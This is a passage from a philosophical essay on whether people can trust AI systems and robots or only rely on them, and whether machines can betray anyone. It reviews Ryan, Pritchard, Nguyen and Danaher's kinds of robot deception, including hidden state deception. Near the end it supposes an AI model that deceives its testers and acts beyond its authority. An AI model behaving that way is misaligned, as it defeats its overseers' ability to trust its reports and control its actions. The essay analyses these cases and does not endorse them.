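Trust and reliability also differ in how they relate to their opposites. Philosophers usually treat trust and distrust as contraries, which means you can't both trust and distrust the same person about the same matter, but you can do neither. D'Cruz attributes this view to Trudy Govier, among others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* quotes Karen Jones's remark that "between them lies a neutral space". D'Cruz says he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, because the question has never come up.

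Reliability and unreliability, by contrast, always add up to one, so there is no neutral space between them. Even a 50% chance of working isn't neutral, since brakes that work only half the time are terrible.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because trust is an attitude and reliability is a property, but the difference remains if we compare attitudes with attitudes and properties with properties. The opposite of relying on someone is not relying on them, and you must do one or the other. Trustworthiness seems to differ from reliability in that someone can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy about something. Hawley's colleagues, for example, are neither when it comes to buying her champagne on Fridays, because they have never undertaken to do it. We can still say how reliably they buy it, which is hardly ever.

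In everyday speech, a car that breaks down once a year may be neither reliable nor unreliable. But it still falls between the two on a single scale, and a better car would be further along it. D'Cruz's colleagues, who are neither trusted nor distrusted as financial planners, aren't halfway between trusted and distrusted.

Paul Faulkner disagrees with the usual view, at least about trust as a general attitude towards someone. According to D'Cruz, Faulkner thinks that when we can no longer take for granted how a person will act, we are left with distrust. D'Cruz replies that this is true at most of trust we have lost, not of trust we never had, and he doubts that it is always true even of lost trust. You might learn that someone who had never let you down had no choice in the matter. You could then infer little about her from her record, but you needn't start to suspect her.

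Distrust is also more than a low estimate of someone's reliability. In another of D'Cruz's examples, a financier buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. He believes they have committed to repaying their loans and expects that they won't, but it seems wrong to say he distrusts them, since he is hoping they will fail. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be a defensive response to someone who seems threatening. The example is a problem for Hawley, whose definition implies that the financier does distrust the borrowers.

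Distrust also tends to spread from one matter to another. If I distrust your offer to rewire my house, I probably suspect that you don't know the limits of your competence, which gives me a reason to doubt you about the plumbing as well. One lie can cast doubt on everything a person has said. Faults in machines can also be signs of other faults, but a broken car radio gives little reason to doubt the brakes.

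### The case for symmetry

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Diego Gambetta and Russell Hardin, describes what Jones calls risk-assessment views, which would make trust and reliability much more alike. On these views, we trust people when we think there is little risk in relying on them, and they are trustworthy if they are willing to do what we trust them to do, whatever their reason. Trust is then an expectation of reliability. A defender of this view can say that betrayal is one kind of failure, and that it seems special only because it comes with a strong emotion.

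This view is simple, and it easily handles trivial cases such as the unboiled pasta water, in which someone breaches our trust and we feel almost nothing. It can also be defended against an objection about supervision. According to the encyclopedia, the more we monitor people beyond a certain point, the less we trust them. A hidden camera may make a babysitter more reliable, but parents who install one seem to trust her less. A defender of symmetry can reply that reliability always depends on the stated conditions. The parents expect her to behave well while they are watching but have doubts about how she behaves when they aren't, and by "trust" we usually mean the expectation about unwatched behaviour.

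The defender still has to explain why some failures provoke the strong emotion and others don't. A good answer is that anger changes what people do. The thief may stop stealing if his employer is furious with him, but anger has no effect on a broken pump. This would also explain why we aren't angry with a chauffeur who faints, since our anger wouldn't have kept him conscious.

But anger can also make a clumsy courier more careful. Suppose that shouting at him halves his losses, while the thief goes on stealing despite being shouted at. The thief still betrays the company, because of what he owes it and what he knowingly does. If betrayal were just the kind of failure that anger helps to prevent, the courier would be the traitor and the thief would merely be unreliable.

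A defender of symmetry could accept this and say that betrayal is the wrong of breaking faith with someone, not a failure of trust. Betrayal would be common among people who trust each other, but only because they usually owe each other something. Trust and reliability could then be as alike as the risk-assessment views imply. This position is consistent and can account for the civil servant whom nobody in the security service trusts. But a defender who takes it can no longer treat betrayal as one kind of failure with a strong emotion attached.

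## The argument that machines cannot betray

If betraying people means breaking faith with them, it seems that machines can't do it. Several philosophers go further and conclude that nobody can trust a machine either. Their argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. People can trust only what can betray them.
2. Only something that has motives, makes commitments or is responsible for what it does can betray anyone.
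3. Machines don't have motives, make commitments or bear responsibility.
4. Therefore, machines cannot betray anyone.
5. Therefore, people cannot trust machines but can only rely on them.

Conclusion 4 follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, while conclusion 5 also requires premise 1. Someone who rejects premise 1 can therefore agree that machines never betray anyone and still trust them. Writers on both sides often treat the two conclusions as one, perhaps because Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment seems to support both.

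Premise 1 extends the possibility reading from people to things, but most of the evidence for that reading was about friends, flatmates and colleagues. Even if everyone we trust could betray us, some things we trust might not be able to.

Premise 2 lists three alternatives because philosophers disagree about what a betrayer must have. This makes premise 2 easier to accept but premise 3 harder to defend, since the argument works only if machines lack all three.

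### What machines lack

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that AI systems should be trustworthy, as well as the people who build and run them. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) objects that the proposal treats machines too much like people. It sorts theories of trust into three kinds. On rational accounts, trusting people means predicting that they will do something, whatever their motives. On affective accounts, such as those of Baier and Jones, it means expecting them to act from good will. On normative accounts, it means expecting them to do what they ought to do.

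| Requirement for trust | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI meet it, in Ryan's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other will do it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Belief that the other is competent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Vulnerability to what the other does | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | no | yes | yes | no |
| A particular motive | no | good will | commitment to the relationship | no |

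Ryan's everyday examples of mere reliance are a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the sofa while its owner is at work. He thinks that people can be disappointed in such cases but can't justly feel betrayed. The dog differs from the machines, though, because dogs have motives and feelings, and many are obviously fond of their owners. If a dog can't betray anyone, it must lack something else, presumably a commitment to leave the sofa alone. An AI system that somehow acquired feelings might therefore still be unable to betray anyone.

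Ryan also discusses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani needs to rush his wife to hospital, but Johnny refuses to drive through a red light and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice. The story is a poor test, since a human chauffeur who refused to drive through a red light wouldn't have betrayed him either. Tavani's reaction is also awkward for Ryan, since Baier allowed that people might only feel let down when trust fails.

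Ryan excludes AI from affective trust because nothing matters to it. Since it feels nothing, it can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. But a bank feels nothing either, and Jones thinks firms have wills. Ryan accepts that people can trust organisations, and reports that some philosophers consider this a complicated way of trusting the people in them. If they are right, he can still hold that trust requires conscious feeling in whoever is trusted. But if people can trust the bank itself, trust doesn't require such feeling, and the case against AI has to depend on commitment or responsibility.

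The argument from responsibility is better. Andreas Matthias argues that when a machine learns for itself, nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for the harm it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made the decision. He is right that firms shouldn't escape blame so easily, but this doesn't show that the machine deserves none. When an employee crashes a company car, both the employee and the employer may be responsible. A better reason for not blaming the car is that nobody can hold it to account. An engineer can make it drive more safely, but it can't regret the crash or resolve to do better. A chatbot can produce the words of an apology, though it is doubtful whether it means them.

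Commitments raise a similar problem. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she can claim a refund next week. If the refund never arrives, she will complain to the airline, and referring her to the chatbot would be a poor defence. The chatbot produced the promise, but the airline must keep it. This is so even though Hawley thinks that answering a question about beer is enough to commit a speaker to telling the truth, which might suggest that the chatbot has committed itself.

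In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), the sociologists and roboticists Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues argue that robots cannot betray people, because betrayal always involves both self-interest and an intention to harm, and robots have neither. A robot can still disappoint people by malfunctioning, or because they have overestimated it.

This definition is too narrow, as the case of the author who sent his paper to a rival journal shows. However, Wacquez and colleagues could drop it and still argue that robots can't betray anyone. They also think that trust between people gives both sides obligations and entitles them to make claims on each other, and they point out that it would be incongruous to tell a robot to treat you as you deserve. This is a better argument, since it applies even to betrayals without malice.

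### Trust in objects

Ryan accepts that AI meets every requirement of the rational account, but he argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust. One of his reasons is that it leaves out betrayal. This reason can't support premise 1, because whether an account of trust can leave out betrayal is the point in dispute.

Ryan's other reason, which he takes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, doesn't depend on betrayal. He argues that trust must be more than a prediction from past performance, because people make peace with old enemies and give second chances to those with poor records. But people also give machines second chances, as when a man keeps trusting a van that has broken down twice. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Ryan's requirement of confidence. He says he couldn't trust a friend to climb Everest with him if the friend promised to but never followed through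 on such plans.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts the first conclusion without the second. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, such as a wife's trust in her husband, from object trust, such as a skydiver's trust in her parachute. Both involve relying on something, but interpersonal trust demands more. When a device lets us down, it disappoints our expectations, whereas a person who lets us down betrays our trust. (This is too quick about people, as the late author shows, but it doesn't affect what he says about devices.)

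Despite his title, Pritchard does not object to trusting machines as such. He argues that generative AI deserves neither sort of trust as a source of information. To deserve interpersonal trust, an informant must at least believe what she tells you. Pritchard uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. A pupil who gave up her own creationist beliefs because of these lessons might feel betrayed on learning what her teacher believed, even though the lessons were correct.

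Pritchard argues that generative AI can't meet this condition because it doesn't understand the information it presents, and so can neither believe nor disbelieve it. He sees it as more like a thermometer than a liar. He attributes the opposing view to the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding, though he acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether these systems understand anything. He leaves open whether a future kind of AI could earn interpersonal trust, but doubts that AI agents will, because they extend the same technology.

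Pritchard's objection to object trust doesn't depend on understanding. He thinks something is trustworthy only if it is safe, meaning it couldn't easily fail. A parachute that opens 99% of the time might have a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He calls such a parachute reliable but untrustworthy, and thinks generative AI can likewise be accurate most of the time without being safe.

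Two parachutes that each open 99% of the time give a skydiver the same chance of survival if conditions stay the same. But a parachute that nearly fails on every dry day will probably fail more often on a damp one. Pritchard's idea of safety is therefore useful even to someone who thinks only in probabilities, because it directs attention to what would happen if conditions changed slightly.

Other philosophers and computer scientists have described trust without mentioning betrayal, in ways that apply to machines. As Viehoff explains in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), Ferrario, Loi and Viganò define "simple trust" as being willing and planning to rely on something without gathering more information about whether it can do the job. Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh take a functionalist view, which starts from what trust does for the person who trusts. Trust lets her act when she can't check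 everything herself, whether she is depending on a surgeon or a satnav.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp tie trustworthiness more closely to obligation. In their view, a trustworthy AI system meets the obligations that come with its function. A system for diagnosing cancer, for example, ought to identify tumours correctly because that is what it is for. J. Adam Carter comments that this works well for systems whose function is to represent something accurately, but risks counting too many other systems as untrustworthy. Even where the account works, the system ought to identify tumours only in the sense that a heart ought to pump blood or a kettle ought to boil water. A system that misses a tumour has fallen short of a standard, but it hasn't wronged the patient. If Simion and Kelp are right, machines can be untrustworthy without being able to betray anyone.

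Wacquez and colleagues argue that robots meet none of the conditions for trust between people, but they propose a broader notion of trust as a way of engaging with the world before reflecting on it. On this view, a robot that breaks its user's expectations can damage her trust, and even leave her with a sense of rupture, without having betrayed her.

Defenders of the second conclusion can reply that all this is confident reliance, not trust. But once they accept that people can have the same attitude to parachutes and satnavs, much of the disagreement is about which word to use. Their remaining claim is that people can't trust machines the way they trust friends, which Pritchard already accepts.

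### Feeling betrayed by a rope

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen also thinks that people can trust things, but he disputes a different premise. He accepts Baier's view that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, and argues that people can feel betrayed by things.

On his account, trusting something to do its job is an attitude of not questioning that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept at once that it will do the job and to resist reopening the question. A novice climber who keeps telling herself that the rope will hold is relying on it but doesn't yet trust it. One training method has climbers jump off repeatedly until falling bores them. An experienced climber no longer thinks about the rope and can give all her attention to the climb.

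Nguyen's account also explains distrust of things, which Hawley has difficulty explaining. To distrust something is to keep questioning it, as the painter does with his cracked ladder. People can also be neutral about something, neither questioning it nor resisting questioning it. Nguyen trusts pavements, distrusts icy ground and is neutral about the average hiking path.

He supports his claim about betrayal with examples from ordinary writing. In one, a woman who had survived an earthquake wrote that being betrayed by the ground felt like "the ultimate treachery". He suggests that philosophers find such remarks odd partly because most of them have led comfortable lives. But he doesn't think the ground deserves moral criticism. In his account, people use trust to make outside things part of their own functioning, much as they use their hands and memories. When one of these things fails, they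 feel alienated from something that had seemed part of them, and he calls this feeling a type of betrayal, or at least something close to it.

This is meant to explain why a collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying while a sudden failure of a car's steering provokes a sharper reaction. It also fits a phone that starts scrolling by itself. But Nguyen says that people also feel betrayed when a tree they are climbing collapses, and it is hard to see how a tree could become part of someone in an afternoon. More simply, the steering and the tree both fail suddenly and dangerously. A bookshelf that fell on someone's bed at night might provoke the same reaction.

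Integration also explains betrayals between people less well than he suggests. He says that careless payroll staff make him furious but don't make him feel betrayed, because betrayal is more intimate. But the man at the bus stop was a stranger to the woman hiding from her husband, and he still betrayed her.

Nguyen has good evidence that people are disposed to feel something worse than disappointment when certain things fail them. That supports a version of the readiness reading for objects. It doesn't refute premise 2 if betrayal is a wrong, because he agrees that a rope can't wrong anyone. He argues that the feeling is appropriate because a part that fails lets down the whole. But something like malfunction is enough to explain why it is appropriate. A pianist may be right to be horrified when she loses control of her fingers, even though her fingers couldn't answer a complaint.

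### Robots that hide what they can do

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks some robots can betray people in a fuller sense. He distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. In external state deception, a robot gives a false impression of the world. For example, a medical robot might exaggerate an illness to sell treatment. In superficial state deception, a robot seems to have a capacity or feeling that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity or state that it has, such as by turning its eyes away from someone while filming her with a hidden camera.

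Danaher argues that this third kind can be a betrayal if the robot and the person have a thick relationship, in Margalit's sense. He answers the objection that robots can only pretend to be friends by arguing that nobody can observe another mind directly, so behaviour is the best evidence of what others feel. If a robot consistently behaves as a friend would, in enough different situations, its user is entitled to treat it as one. He calls this view ethical behaviourism, and stresses that it concerns the evidence for feelings rather than what feelings are. A robot that has shared years of someone's life may therefore owe her loyalty, but one that makes coffee in a café probably doesn't.

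However, behaviour is better evidence in some cases than in others. An actor's tears are weak evidence of grief, even though he has a brain, because we know why he is crying. If a company has designed a robot to seem affectionate so that people will buy it, its affectionate behaviour is weak evidence for the same reason. Danaher could reply that the actor stops crying when the play ends, whereas the robot never stops, but the company could have designed the robot to keep performing indefinitely.

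He also finds it ironic that if all friendship with robots is fake, critics can't easily explain what is special about being deceived by one. But fake friendships can involve betrayal too. A spy who marries a diplomat to read his papers betrays him even if she never loved him. If the robot's friendship is fake, critics can still say that someone at the company, rather than the robot itself, has used it to betray the owner.

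In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to Danaher's three kinds of deception. They recruited 507 people online, gave each person one of three stories to read, and kept the answers of 498.

| Kind of deception | Story | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| External state | A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon. | moderately deceptive; people generally approved |
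| Superficial state | A robot that can't feel anything complains of soreness while moving a couch, so a colleague sends for someone else. | about as deceptive as the first; people generally disapproved |
| Hidden state | A cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. | the most deceptive; people approved of it least |

In the study reported in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024), participants rated how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100, and their approval from −100 to +100. They also explained how they would justify its behaviour and whether anyone else had been deceptive. Most people who read about the cleaning robot thought its behaviour unjustifiable, though some suggested it might be filming for security. About half of those who read about the couch also found no justification.

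The results fit Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the worst of the three. They count against his claim that superficial state deception usually isn't deception at all, though a survey can't refute a claim about what people ought to think. A more serious problem is that the survey used only one story for each kind of deception. Secretly filming a guest would be outrageous even with an ordinary camera, and many people think it is kind to lie to spare a dying patient's feelings, whoever does it. The ratings may therefore reflect what happened in the stories more than the type of deception.

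The experiment also can't show whether people regard hidden state deception as betrayal. Rosero and colleagues asked participants about deception and approval, not betrayal, and the guest had no relationship with the cleaning robot. A better test would put the camera in a companion robot that had lived with someone for years and ask participants who, if anyone, had betrayed that person.

### Betrayal by the makers

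People who read about the hidden camera often blamed someone other than the robot, such as its developers or owner. This fits Danaher's own suggestion that users of a robot should ask whose motives its signals serve. He compares the situation to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes love letters for his handsome friend Christian, and Roxane falls in love with the letters' author without knowing who he is.

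Suppose a company sells a diary app, promises to keep the entries private, and then has the app send them to advertisers. The app works exactly as the company wants. The company has used it to betray its customers, as a civil servant might use an envelope to pass on state secrets. The app's reliability makes the betrayal worse, because an app that kept crashing would have sent fewer entries.

Not every harmful machine involves such a betrayal. If the entries leak through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, the customers may still deserve compensation, but the company hasn't betrayed them. If it knew about the fault and kept quiet to protect its sales, the case is much closer to betrayal. The customers can't tell which has happened by examining the app, because it may behave the same way in both cases.

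Tavani and Jeff Buechner suggest that people can trust networks that include humans and machines. On eBay, for example, a buyer depends on technical staff, other users and software, without knowing most of them. Ryan replies that the buyer trusts the company and its staff, and only relies on the software. His view seems too strict if she can trust the company for one thing and its software for another. But he is right that trusting a network doesn't mean trusting everything in it. A passenger may trust an airline without having any attitude towards its baggage scanners.

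According to Viehoff, Philip Nickel thinks that doctors can trust a diagnostic system by giving it discretion over something valuable and expecting it to serve its purpose. If the system fails, they blame its designer. Viehoff objects that if you feel betrayed by the engineer who designed your phone, you were trusting the engineer and not the phone.

The objection isn't decisive, because someone can trust a machine's makers without trusting the machine, or the reverse. Nguyen points out that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know how it has survived years of use, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. She may trust the manufacturer completely and still throw the rope away. Conversely, a patient may trust her pacemaker without knowing who made it. If she later learns that the firm hid a defect, she has a complaint against the firm, but it doesn't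 follow that she had been trusting it, since a person can be wronged by someone she wasn't trusting, as in Israel's example of the loveless marriage.

### Whether to change the concept

Viehoff thinks philosophers should ask which concept of trust would be best to have, as well as which one people already use. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. He proposes four tests for a good concept of trust: it should distinguish trust from reliance, explain why trusting can be rational and help people cooperate, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and leave room for distrust.

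He compares concepts that apply only to agents with broader ones like Nguyen's, and concludes that neither kind is clearly better if everyone uses and understands the same one. The narrower concepts help people notice when others might respond to being trusted. The broader ones help people decide when to stop checking things, which matters for phones and cars as well as for people.

The test about feelings seems to favour the narrower concepts, since betrayal normally occurs between people. Viehoff replies that even between people, breaches of trust often provoke a much milder feeling than betrayal. If a student misses an online appointment, he feels slightly annoyed. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert may feel far worse. Viehoff suggests that all these cases involve the sudden reversal of an expectation, and that a concept of trust needs to preserve this element of surprise.

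But surprise is a poor substitute for betrayal. The civil servant's treason was predictable and still a betrayal, while a driver who expects rain and gets sunshine is surprised, but hardly anyone would say her trust was broken. Viehoff would do better to say that breaches of trust need not feel like betrayals, as the student's missed appointment shows.

Ryan takes more seriously the worry that people will confuse the two concepts. A lonely man who reads that his companion app is "trustworthy" may think it cares about him, when the company means only that it rarely crashes. Ryan fears that such confusion will mislead people about what AI can do and help companies avoid responsibility. Others suspect that companies encourage talk of trustworthy AI because it makes people less wary of their products.

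Viehoff doesn't think this settles the matter, because a narrower concept makes it harder to express distrust. Suppose a traveller has to pass through a border gate that uses facial recognition, and she suspects that it often misidentifies people like her. She can't say she isn't relying on it, because she has no other way through. If we can distrust only agents, she can't properly say she distrusts it either. She needs a way to say that she depends on the gate and is worried about it, and nearly everyone would say "I don't trust it."

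Pritchard's two labels would meet most of these needs without changing what anyone says at a border. The company could claim that its app deserves object trust, and the lonely man would be less likely to misunderstand. The labels also help with a case that Viehoff considers a problem for combining the two concepts. If Kant's neighbours stopped checking whether he would appear on time, they trusted him according to Nguyen but not according to Baier. Both can be right if the neighbours had object trust in his habits but no interpersonal trust in him. The name "object trust" is then slightly misleading, since its object can be a person, but the distinction is useful enough to justify it.

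### Whether we should want machines that could betray us

Someone might see a machine's inability to betray as an advantage. If a thing must be capable of betraying us to deserve interpersonal trust, then building a machine that deserved it would mean building one that could betray us. A family choosing a robot to look after a frail grandfather might therefore prefer one that was merely reliable.

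This would spare them betrayal by the robot, but not necessarily harm. A robot that often gives the grandfather the wrong medicine harms him as much as a spiteful nurse who does so equally often. The family would also lose a robot that cares about them. When Mel ran short of the boy's medicine, his safety depended on her caring enough to work out what to do. A merely reliable robot is reliable only under stated conditions, which didn't include the shortage. Still, if nobody knows how to build a machine with Mel's loyalty, a robot that stops and calls for help is better than one that only seems loyal.

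Suppose a company tests a new AI model and finds that it deceives the testers and does things it has no authority to do. Its behaviour resembles that of a solicitor who has authority to sell a client's flat but also sells the furniture and lies about it. Few people would hesitate to call the solicitor's behaviour a betrayal, but on the accounts discussed above, the model's behaviour is not one.

| Account | What kind of failure it was | Whether the model betrayed anyone |
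|---|---|---|
| Ryan | a failure of something people can only rely on | no; it isn't a moral agent |
| Wacquez and colleagues | a breach of what its users expected | no, unless it had interests of its own and meant to harm someone |
| Pritchard | a failure to deserve object trust, if it could easily exceed its limits | no; devices only disappoint |
| Simion and Kelp | a failure to meet an obligation, if keeping to its limits was part of its function | not required for it to be untrustworthy |
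| Nguyen | a failure of something the testers were still questioning | no; they hadn't yet come to trust it |
| Danaher | hidden state deception, if it concealed what it could do or was doing | only if it had a thick relationship with the person it deceived |

Most of these verdicts would still hold if the model turned out to have pursued a goal that nobody gave it. Danaher allows that a sophisticated robot's goals might be its own, in which case not every deception could be traced back to its makers. But a robot could have its own goals without owing anyone loyalty. A fox that raids a henhouse is pursuing its own goals, and the farmer doesn't feel betrayed because he never thought it owed him loyalty.

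The company is easier to judge. If it had released the model and assured customers that the model kept within its limits, despite knowing from its tests that this was false, the customers could have accused the company of betraying their trust. O'Neil and Hinchman would agree, whatever they thought about the model.
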